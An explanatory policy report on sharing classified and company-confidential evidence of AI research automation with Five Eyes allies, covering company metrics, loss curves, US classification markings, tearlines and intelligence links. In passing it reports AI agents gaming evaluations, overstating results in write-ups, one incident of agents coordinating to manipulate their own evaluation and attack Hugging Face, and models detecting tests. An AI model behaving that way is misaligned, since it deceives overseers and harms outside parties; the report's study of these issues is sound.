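# Sharing classified evidence of AI research automation with allies

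## What is the evidence of AI research automation, and who holds it?

AI research automation, which companies and officials mostly call "AI R&D automation", is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. It is already ordinary practice at the leading companies. The *Technical primer*, a background paper that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, reports that AI agents (systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

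Recursive self-improvement is the end point of AI research automation, where AI systems build better successors with little or no human work. It works as a feedback loop in which a more capable system does more research, and that research yields a more capable system. Nobody knows how far or how fast the loop will run, and AISI allows that progress could slow down as well as speed up. It is also unclear where ordinary use of AI tools becomes recursive self-improvement, a question Jackson addresses in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The evidence therefore nearly always concerns the degree of automation. A government would learn that machines had taken over some share of some kind of work, and that progress had perhaps sped up as a result, but it is unlikely to learn all at once that recursive self-improvement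 has happened.

A government that learns this from secret material and wants to tell its allies is the originating state. It holds the evidence and decides who may see it. In most examples the originating state is the United States, where most of the leading companies are. The government it offers the evidence to is the receiving ally.

An ally wants early warning mainly because automated AI research could leave it less time to respond. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (GovAI, September 2026), by Alan Chan and co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel. The paper argues that this could compress years of progress into months. Capabilities useful for cyber attack or biological misuse would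 then arrive sooner, possibly before anyone had measured them or built safeguards. A modest lead could also become decisive, and even the prospect of that could provoke a conflict. A country that hosts none of the leading laboratories would see little of this itself, and would find out from a product launch or a newspaper unless somebody told it first.

Three bodies matter most to whether evidence of AI research automation could be shared with allies. The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the British science ministry that tests advanced AI models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, which was called the US AI Safety Institute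 until June 2025.

### What the companies hold

The companies that build the models hold most of the evidence, including the best of it. When a researcher gives an agent a task, the session leaves a record, so the company can count how many tasks succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the latter as a 75% failure rate, which is more useful for judging how close AI research is to full automation.

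OpenAI had described its method in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier sorts the sessions by how long the task would have taken a person and by whether it succeeded, and the company leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. The resulting success rate directly measures how often agents do what researchers ask when the outcome is clear, but not how much faster the research goes. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. It understates the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, and overstates it if they have learned to keep back the tasks that agents do badly.

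A second measure is the volume of agent work, which is recorded in logs. In mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of output. The median researcher's daily AI use, valued at list prices, rose from a little over $600 at that time to $2,400 in October, according to OpenAI's figures, though more expensive models could account for part of the increase.

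It is harder to tell what all this activity produces. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but also that its supply of computing power had grown a lot since 2025, which would have raised the number anyway. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents wrote. The most persuasive detail may be that fewer researchers were attending the sessions where other teams helped them fix broken experiments, and that one team had stopped holding the sessions. This is direct evidence that agents have taken over some real work, though only a small piece of it. As agents take over the easy tasks, the tasks they cannot do fill more of the researchers' time and limit the overall pace of research.

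Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of work that AI does. According to GovAI, the company reported in August that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This share does not directly measure how much faster the work is going. If AI did that 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger speedup would have to come from agents also speeding up the work that people still lead, or from agents doing far more of the delegated work than people would have done.

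Yet METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, arrived at a larger number. It examined Anthropic's internal data and documents in the autumn and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, summarised the findings in a letter to a House of Commons committee. METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed a majority of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with considerable uncertainty. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for more than 0.5 of the increase, and everything else (more computing power, more staff, better human ideas) accounts for the rest. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed.

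This is the strongest piece of evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at a leading company, but it is still a judgement about causes. METR's staff did not measure AI's contribution as they would a success rate. Much of the material they saw could plausibly be read in several ways, and both they and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic also expressed different levels of confidence to different audiences. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version of the same report, the central estimate was just under 2, and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

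In a comment on METR's report, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation that does not depend on AI doing research (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results). Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup only in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later. The objection is a good one, and the public data cannot rule it out. METR may well have seen evidence that does, but if so, Anthropic has redacted it.

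### What a training-loss curve can show

Companies also hold a measure taken directly from training, the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, when it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a body of text that the model has never seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it faced two equally likely tokens.

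In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, calculated with natural logarithms, fell by roughly 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

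OpenAI's base models have been getting better at predicting OpenAI's code, and the improvement has been much faster since early 2026. The evidence for this is direct, but concluding from it that AI research is being automated takes two further steps, both of which are contestable.

The first step is to infer capability from loss. Loss does not measure the effect of the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and write programs, as Kaplan stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) when he released Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Models with similar loss can therefore differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's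 loss broke from its trend while two broad indexes of capability did not. To explain this, METR's researchers hypothesized in a lightly reviewed note that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Comparing companies is harder still, because they cut text into tokens differently and train on different data, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes. It adds that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

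The second step is to infer that AI caused the faster progress, and again there is a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, according to gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, and the bend in the curve coincides with a model that OpenAI's president had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the company fixed a problem, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and caught up. gw does not insist that this explanation is right, only that it should be the default until a better one is found. That seems fair. A sharp bend in a loss curve is a good reason to ask a company what changed, but it doesn't show what caused the bend.

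More figures of the same kind may not end such disputes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held an expert workshop on AI research automation in July 2025, which it described in *When AI Builds AI*. The participants disagreed about how far automation could go because they started from different assumptions, and people who do so can each read the same new data as support for their own side. An originating state that shares a loss curve should expect the receiving ally's experts to split in the same way.

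### What government testers hold

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, and CAISI does similar work in the United States. Both can test some models before release, so a government can hold results on a model that has not been announced. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. But a test result shows only what a particular model did on particular tasks on a particular date. If a model can do a research task in AISI's test environment, that does not establish whether the company uses it for research, how much, or to what effect.

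The closest public evidence to a direct test of AI as a researcher comes from a private group, Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training technique. Their results were compared with a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol's best method achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

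Those models date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The more lasting lesson is that agents' own reports can mislead. Anyone who had read only those reports would have concluded that AI could invent training techniques, and the researchers learned otherwise only by checking each result by hand. The findings are in some tension with OpenAI's figures but hardly contradict them, since an agent can finish half of the well-defined jobs people give it and still be poor at finding something new.

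On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page letter to the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. His office published it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The letter combines AISI's own test results with figures from inside the companies, and the distinction matters for determining who holds the evidence.

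ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary, gives more recent company figures. OpenAI's researchers now direct nearly six agent-workdays for each workday of their own, up from half of one at the start of the year. OpenAI has also placed a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its "High" category for AI self-improvement for the first time. Around 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged some 100,000 agent records, and people looked at about 50 of them, so a company does not necessarily know what is in its own logs. The summary also reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, so for a while Hugging Face held the best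 evidence about OpenAI's agents.

AISI's results concern what models can do and how they behave under test. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) highlights AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, then by February every five months or less, and that the strongest models since then had improved even faster. These findings are only indirectly relevant to AI research automation. They suggest that models can sustain long technical work, and they are an example of the harm that faster AI progress would bring sooner.

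Other results in the letter cast doubt on testing itself. ai-monitor reports that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in the two, so a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be. METR's study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

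Government testers' larger weakness is their limited access to models. Companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester sees them, and may never release some of them. If AI is speeding up research, those models are doing it. Testers also depend on the companies' goodwill. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, a story that reached the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If a tester has reported nothing about a new model, it may therefore be only because they have not been given access to it.

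### What intelligence agencies hold

Intelligence agencies publish next to nothing about what they collect on foreign AI laboratories, so this paragraph infers what they could learn from the methods they are known to have. Satellite images and electricity data can show the size of a data centre, and trade records can show how many chips a laboratory has bought. An intercepted message or a source on the staff might reveal what the laboratory's researchers think is happening. Only intercepted messages and human sources bear closely on whether AI research is being automated, and agencies guard these most closely.

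Buildings and chips look much the same whether people or AI systems are doing the research, so counting them reveals little about automation. For example, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments on 7 August, and in the following week the processors allotted to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers shifted to other models, which made up about 85% of the drop, and the total across the training workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. An agency watching the power supply from outside would probably have missed the cut in the company's most advanced research.

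Evidence from a human source can be genuine but hard to interpret. Suppose an agency obtains a message in which a foreign laboratory's director writes that agents now run most of the experiments. The message proves that the director wrote this. To judge whether it is true, an analyst would need to know what the director counts as an experiment, how often the agents' results survive a check, and whether the director was trying to impress a minister. METR's staff could not agree on how to interpret much of what they saw at Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation and access to internal data and documents. An analyst with a few stolen fragments will be in a worse position, even if the fragments are genuine.

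OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures about themselves, but a laboratory in a rival state may publish nothing, or publish figures meant to mislead. An ally that wanted to know whether such a laboratory was also automating AI research could find out only from an intelligence agency.

### How much is already public

By early December 2026, much of the evidence was public. Anyone can look up OpenAI's task-success rates, METR's conclusion about Anthropic, both companies' loss curves, and the AISI letter. Kaplan remarked that laboratories rarely share loss data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he judged it worthwhile. What remains secret has been changing, mostly because companies have chosen to disclose more.

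AISI wrote its primer partly to set out what evidence would help governments and the public track AI research automation. GovAI lists what companies should have to report: the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics in four categories, adding measures such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. Two companies have published some evidence on the extent of automation and the pace of progress, but much less is available on research spending and on who or what makes high-stakes research decisions.

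The evidence that remains secret is protected in two ways. Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret and that only cleared people with a need to know may see. It would certainly include reports from intelligence sources, and might include test results on an unreleased model that is good at hacking. Company-confidential information is what a company protects by contract and trade-secret law, whether or not a government has classified it. It includes the agent records themselves, the training methods that explain a bend in a loss curve, and most of what convinced METR. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

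A British parliamentary committee has already tried to obtain that evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. On 4 December White declined to supply the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something is no reason not to show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for the report by 11 December. Neither letter mentions classification. Anthropic's wish to keep its methods from competitors was enough to stop a close ally's legislature from seeing why METR had reached its published conclusion.

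## Which rules keep secret evidence from an ally?

An American document about AI research automation has to pass several legal checks before a British official can read it. An American official first decides whether to classify it. The agency that wrote it decides who else may use it and which countries may see it. A disclosure officer then approves the transfer, and somebody may have to write a shorter version that leaves out the sources. Separately, company confidentiality and export law can block the release of the underlying data even after the government has agreed to share the conclusion.

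### What the United States may classify

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules. Only officials with written authority may make the initial decision to classify information, and the information must meet three tests. First, the government must own or control it, or have produced or commissioned it. Second, it must belong to one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Third, the official must reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage. The information is classified as Confidential if the official expects damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

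The order is old but still in force. As of 2022, neither the first Trump administration nor the Biden administration had issued a new one (Congressional Research Service, 2022). In August 2026, the head of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, still described it as the order that defines the rules (ISOO, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026).

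For AI, the test of ownership or control matters most. OpenAI's records of its agents' work belong to OpenAI. Even if they showed that agents were doing nearly all of the company's research, the government could not classify them just because they were alarming. Work under a government contract is different, because the company produces it for the government. Under the order, a contractor who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. But the leading companies do most of their research for themselves.

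Some company evidence does reach the government. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). What officials learn by testing a model in that period is information the government has produced, so they may classify it if it meets the other tests for classification. A copy of the company's own logs is a harder case. The government arguably controls the copy, but classifying it would achieve little because the company could still publish the original.

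An assessment that government analysts base on those logs is much easier to classify, because they produced it. The White House order allows officials to classify even a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not, and if that new information meets the usual standard for classification. For example, analysts could combine a dozen published figures on task success, computing power and staffing into a Secret estimate of when a company will have automated its research.

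Officials may not classify information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment, and they must leave it unclassified if they significantly doubt the need to classify it. A company's wish to keep its training methods from competitors is therefore not a valid reason to classify them. Other rules protect those methods and are harder to get around than classification.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" as soon as someone creates it, without an official having to classify it. The United States may give it to another government only under a formal agreement for cooperation, such as the one it has with Britain. No comparable statute covers AI research, so an AI company can show an ally its own unclassified data without asking a security official, if export law allows it. But the government often has no right to hand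 over the best evidence, because it belongs to someone else.

### Originator control and release markings

Once an agency has classified an assessment, other American agencies may normally pass it among themselves. They may give it to a foreign government only if a statute, directive or presidential instruction permits it, or if the agency that wrote it consents.

That agency can tighten the rules further through originator control (ORCON), under which recipients may not pass on or reuse secret information without the consent of the body that produced it. The conditions are in *Application of Dissemination Controls*, issued in 2012 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. An agency may use ORCON only for listed reasons, chiefly that a report could expose a source or method that the target could then defeat. Recipients also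 need advance permission before taking investigative, operational or legal action on the report. If the same condition bound an ally, the ally could learn that a laboratory had automated most of its research and still have to ask Washington before questioning the laboratory.

Release markings are labels that show which countries may see a document. Separate guidance from 2014 with the same main title, ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, defines four of them:

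- NOFORN (no foreigners) bars release to any foreign government unless the originating agency consents.
- REL TO, followed by a list of countries, lets those countries keep a copy and bars all others.
- DISPLAY ONLY, also followed by a list, lets the countries named look at the information but not keep it.
- RELIDO leaves the decision to a disclosure official, and does not itself permit anything.

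A small exception covers allied staff who work inside the National Security Agency under its director's control. They may see some RELIDO material without a separate review, according to the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, but not signals intelligence or classified military information.

Analysts mark each paragraph separately, and the document takes the most protective marking in it. One NOFORN paragraph makes a 50-page report NOFORN. If every paragraph is releasable but the lists of countries differ, the whole document may go only to countries on all the lists.

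Evidence can also be closed to an ally by default, when nobody has decided whether to release it. Under the December 2016 edition of an ODNI manual, if an analyst reuses a classified paragraph that has no release marking but carries any other control on its distribution, including the one for company secrets, the analyst must mark it NOFORN until the originating agency decides otherwise. The default is the same for information from a foreign government. If an American report quotes a test result from Britain's AISI and nobody has recorded whether Britain agreed to further sharing, the analyst must mark the paragraph NOFORN, and then may not send it back to Britain, even to AISI, without fresh approval.

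### The decision to share

Intelligence Community Directive 403, published as ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, governs the decision to share intelligence with an ally. It dates from 2013, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list of such rules, lists no replacement. The heads of intelligence agencies and the disclosure officers they appoint make the decision. They may share intelligence only if doing so fits American security and foreign policy and they can expect an identifiable benefit to the United States. An ally's need to know is not enough, though the benefit can be as general as supporting an alliance or getting comparable information in return.

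The receiving ally has to meet conditions too. According to ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, the American side should be confident that the ally will protect the material about as well as the United States does, will not pass it to anyone else, and will use it only for the stated purpose. The last condition could be awkward, because if Britain received a warning so that it could prepare its cyber defences, it would need permission to use that warning to justify a new AI law.

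Directive 403 also distinguishes disclosure, which means showing information to an ally, from release, which means handing over a copy. The difference is minor for a short, simple message but matters a lot for technical evidence. An official who has looked at slides for an hour can report the conclusion to London, but nobody there can rerun the calculation without a copy.

Two of the criteria make it especially hard to share evidence about AI companies. Agencies may not share unpublished intelligence about a "US person" unless separate rules under Executive Order 12333 authorise it. The term includes companies incorporated in the United States, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The company's consent is one way to satisfy those rules. Agencies also generally need approval from the Director of National Intelligence to give an ally intelligence about the ally's own country, unless the ally requested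 it, consented to it or helped to obtain it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so this restriction could apply if the United States offered Britain an American assessment of the company. Neither restriction applies to evidence about a laboratory in a rival state, where an agency's main worry is protecting its sources.

Officials who want to brief a foreign minister must first coordinate with the other departments affected if the minister could take the briefing as a statement of American policy. This rule does not apply to briefings for senior intelligence officials, so the head of a British intelligence agency may hear about AI research automation some time before the minister who would have to act on it.

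A routine request should get an answer within seven working days. ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* sets out a faster procedure that overrides NOFORN, but only for imminent threats to life or to the homeland. Planning for anything not expected within 24 hours does not qualify. Research that speeds up over several months would almost certainly not qualify either, however dangerous the government thought it.

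Classified military information comes under the National Disclosure Policy, not Directive 403. If the Defense Department tested a model for military use and wrote up the results, its own disclosure officials would decide whether to share them with an ally. An assessment that combined those results with intelligence reports would probably need approval under both the policy and the directive.

### Tearlines

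If an agency cannot share a report, it may be able to share a tearline, a version written for a wider audience that leaves out sources and methods. Directive 209, ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, requires the facts and judgements in a tearline to be consistent with the original report. The writer may leave out anything that identifies a source, along with material from sensitive foreign partners and several other categories of information.

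Agencies must issue a tearline with any ORCON report that contains threat information, but the directive exempts finished assessments that draw on all kinds of sources. An assessment of AI research automation would most likely be exempt. Another American agency can still request a tearline for it, and should normally get a reply within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the United States or its people.

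Tearlines work well for warnings about events. If an ally learns that a group plans to attack a certain port on Thursday, it can guard the port without knowing who supplied the information, and by Friday it will have some idea whether the warning was right. A claim that research has doubled in speed is much less useful on its own, because there may be no event to wait for and whether to believe the claim depends on what was measured and how. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to include enough about their sources for readers to judge the quality, but a tearline removes much of that information. Directive 209 requires agencies to tell recipients if their view of a source's credibility changes, but the ally still gets only the agency's opinion of the source.

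### Company secrets and export controls

Information that a company gave the government in confidence is marked PROPIN, short for "proprietary information". Even if a disclosure officer has approved its release, under the ODNI manual it may not leave the federal government in any form without the express permission of both the agency that produced the report and the company that supplied the information. The government's own contractors need the same permission to see it. The marking is based on a criminal statute that punishes federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

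In practice this gives the company a veto. Declassifying the report would not remove that veto, because PROPIN also applies to unclassified information. The National Archives' *CUI Category* for proprietary business information, part of the system for sensitive but unclassified material, expressly includes trade secrets and product research. A company might well agree to share, especially with a government tester it already works with. But Anthropic has refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted METR report, so an ally should not count on a company's agreement.

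Export controls are another barrier, and they apply to technical data as well as goods. The University of Michigan's *Markings for Export-controlled Information, Materials and Equipment* gives an example of a cover warning, which states that the law restricts the document's export and that violations carry severe criminal penalties. A document can require this warning even if it is not classified. Technology transfer rules cover both government programmes and private sales, according to the Defense Security Cooperation University's textbook for American officials (2024).

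The government's decision to release its assessment does not license the company to export the information behind it. If a British tester asks the company how it produced a figure, the company has to check whether the answer contains controlled technical data, since explaining such data to a foreigner can count as an export. Published information is generally exempt, so anyone may discuss OpenAI's published loss curve. Whether export controls cover unpublished training methods depends on the content and the destination, and this can change quickly, as it did when the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

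### The British side

Britain classifies material as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. It dropped its Confidential level in 2014, so American Confidential material has no exact British equivalent. British officials have to protect American secrets to an agreed standard and may not pass them on without American consent. A British department that received an American assessment would need that consent before sending it to a university expert for a second opinion. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, an official who makes a damaging disclosure of confidential information from another state commits a crime.

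The duty is mutual. If Britain gives the United States AISI's results in confidence, the White House order requires American agencies to protect them at least as well as Britain does, and presumes that any unauthorised disclosure would damage American national security.

### A worked example

The following document and its figures are invented. An American intelligence agency writes a two-page assessment concluding that research at Company X, an American AI laboratory, has doubled in speed. The company supplied some of its internal data in confidence. It has also agreed that Britain, but no other ally, may see the results of a government test of its unreleased model, as long as the results do not identify the company. The table gives the substance of each paragraph in the assessment. S stands for Secret, NF for NOFORN, PR for PROPIN, OC for ORCON, FVEY for the Five Eyes and GBR for Britain.

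| Paragraph | Substance | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judgement | Research has run about twice as fast since March as in the year before. AI agents probably account for most of the change. Confidence is moderate. | (S//REL TO USA, FVEY) |
| 2. Company logs | The median experiment takes 6 days from proposal to result, down from 12. Agents complete 48% of research tasks unaided, up from 20%. | (S//NF/PR) |
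| 3. Computing power | The company's computing power rose by 40% over the same period. Its internal breakdown suggests that this explains only a small part of the speedup. | (S//NF/PR) |
| 4. Government test | The unreleased model completed 13 of 20 research tasks. Its predecessor completed 6. | (S//REL TO USA, GBR) |
| 5. Human source | A source in a rival state's AI programme reports that the programme stole files from Company X and reached the same estimate. | (S//OC/NF) |

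The whole document is marked SECRET//ORCON/NOFORN/PROPIN, because each of those controls applies to at least one paragraph. Britain cannot have it. Another American agency requests a tearline for Britain, and the originating agency approves this one, marked SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR:

> Research at a leading US AI developer has run about twice as fast since March as in the year before. AI systems probably account for most of the increase. In US government tests, an unreleased model completed 13 of 20 research tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. Confidence in the overall judgement is moderate.

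A version for Australia, Canada and New Zealand would have to omit the test result.

The Secret classification keeps the assessment from any British specialist without a clearance. The ORCON and NOFORN markings on paragraph 5 keep from Britain the only evidence that comes from neither the company nor the American government. Britain also doesn't learn that a rival state may have stolen the laboratory's files, which its ministers might find more urgent than the speedup. The company's name is missing because the company has not consented to its use. British officials can probably guess which of several companies it is, but they can't be certain.

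The largest loss comes from the PROPIN marking on paragraphs 2 and 3, which contain the data needed to check the claim, including the 40% increase in computing power that the tearline omits. A British analyst who had those paragraphs could estimate how much of the doubling in research speed came from that increase. If speed rises in proportion to computing power, the increase makes research 1.4 times as fast, and everything else, including the agents, has to contribute a factor of only 2/1.4, or about 1.43. The two contributions are then almost equal, and the judgement that agents account for "most" of the change barely holds. If speed rises only with the square root of computing power, the increase contributes a factor of about 1.18 and leaves about 1.69 for everything else, which makes the American judgement look much safer. The analyst would want to know which assumption the Americans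 made, and whether the experiments had simply become smaller, since that would also bring the median down from 12 days to 6.

The test result can still be shared, but it can't replace the withheld evidence because it reveals little about how fast the company's research is going. To repeat the test, Britain would need the tasks and access to the model. The American government could supply the tasks, but only Company X could provide the model, and it would have to comply with export law.

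If the Americans showed British officials the tearline without giving them a copy, Britain would have only the officials' notes and no text to compare with later reports.

Only American agencies can use the appeal procedures in Directives 403 and 209, so Britain would need one to make the request on its behalf. That agency could propose different wording, such as an extra sentence saying that computing power also rose substantially, and the originating agency would have to work with it to see whether such wording was possible. If the agencies could not agree, the Director of National Intelligence would decide. But the directives do not let the Director give permission on a company's behalf, so somebody would have to persuade Company X to allow the figures in paragraphs 2 and 3 to be shared.

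## What can the Five Eyes channels carry?

Once American officials have cleared a report for release, they have to send it to a particular allied agency, because the Five Eyes has no headquarters or common staff. It is a set of separate links between agencies that do similar jobs in the five countries, and each link has its own subject and practices. The oldest link is based on a written agreement, now public, about what the members must exchange.

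### The 1946 agreement

The signals-intelligence boards of Britain and the United States signed the British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement, later known as the UKUSA Agreement, on 5 March 1946. The two governments kept the text secret until 2010. It covers only communications intelligence, which is what a country learns by intercepting and decoding other countries' messages. The two sides agreed to exchange the results of every stage, from collecting the messages to breaking the codes and translating the text. Exchange was to be unrestricted unless one side asked to exclude something and the other agreed.

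The rule for methods was looser. Either side could withhold a technique if its special interests required it, but it had to notify the other and describe the technique well enough to convey why it mattered.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined the arrangement over the following decade. The members have since revised the terms and have not published the current version, so the 1946 text is a guide to the principle but may not match today's obligations.

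Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, intercepts a message in which the director of a Chinese laboratory writes that AI agents now run most of its experiments. The 1946 text would clearly cover the message because it is a foreign communication. The NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ, should receive it unless the two sides have agreed on an exclusion. The NSA could withhold how it got the message if it told GCHQ it was doing so.

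The agreement does not help Britain if the laboratory is American. Its definition of a foreign country excludes the United States, Britain and the Commonwealth, so it creates no duty to share intercepted messages among researchers in San Francisco or in London. It also does not cover records that a company gives its own government, because those are not intercepted, and most of the good evidence of AI research automation is in such records. This is the only Five Eyes obligation whose text is public, and it covers the laboratories about which the least evidence exists.

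The agreement also requires each side to get the other's consent before giving communications intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially. A British official would probably need American permission before asking a London AI company for its view of the Chinese director's message.

### The separate links

Four links matter for evidence about AI. The table gives the American and British ends of each. The other three countries have equivalents.

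| Link | American end | British end | What it could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence | NSA | GCHQ | Intercepted messages from a foreign laboratory |
| Cyber security | NSA's cyber directorate; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ | A specific technical finding, such as a weakness that an unreleased model has discovered |
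| Assessment | National Intelligence Council | Joint Intelligence Organisation in the Cabinet Office | A finished judgement that research has sped up, with the reasoning |
| Home affairs | Department of Homeland Security | Home Office | Policy that follows from the evidence |

The CIA and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service also exchange reports from human sources, which might include a source inside a foreign laboratory.

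The first two links overlap heavily. Of the six cyber agencies that signed a joint Five Eyes warning in June 2026, only CISA sits outside a signals-intelligence agency. A cyber agency inside a signals-intelligence agency can receive highly classified reports and also talk to companies and the public. This unusual combination makes the cyber link the quickest way to turn a secret into advice. But the staff of these agencies work on attacks and defences, so a report that a laboratory's research had doubled in speed would give them no vulnerability to fix.

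The assessment staffs are the natural recipients of such a report because their job is to combine different kinds of evidence, say how confident they are, and write for ministers. They also routinely compare drafts with their counterparts, so a British analyst might find out that the Americans had assumed one relationship between computing power and research speed when another was just as plausible. However, few of them are likely to have trained a large model.

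Neither AISI nor CAISI is on any of these links. AISI has the people in the British government best able to judge a report on AI research automation, but they would see it only if the agency that received it passed it on. Under originator control, that agency would first have to ask Washington for permission.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

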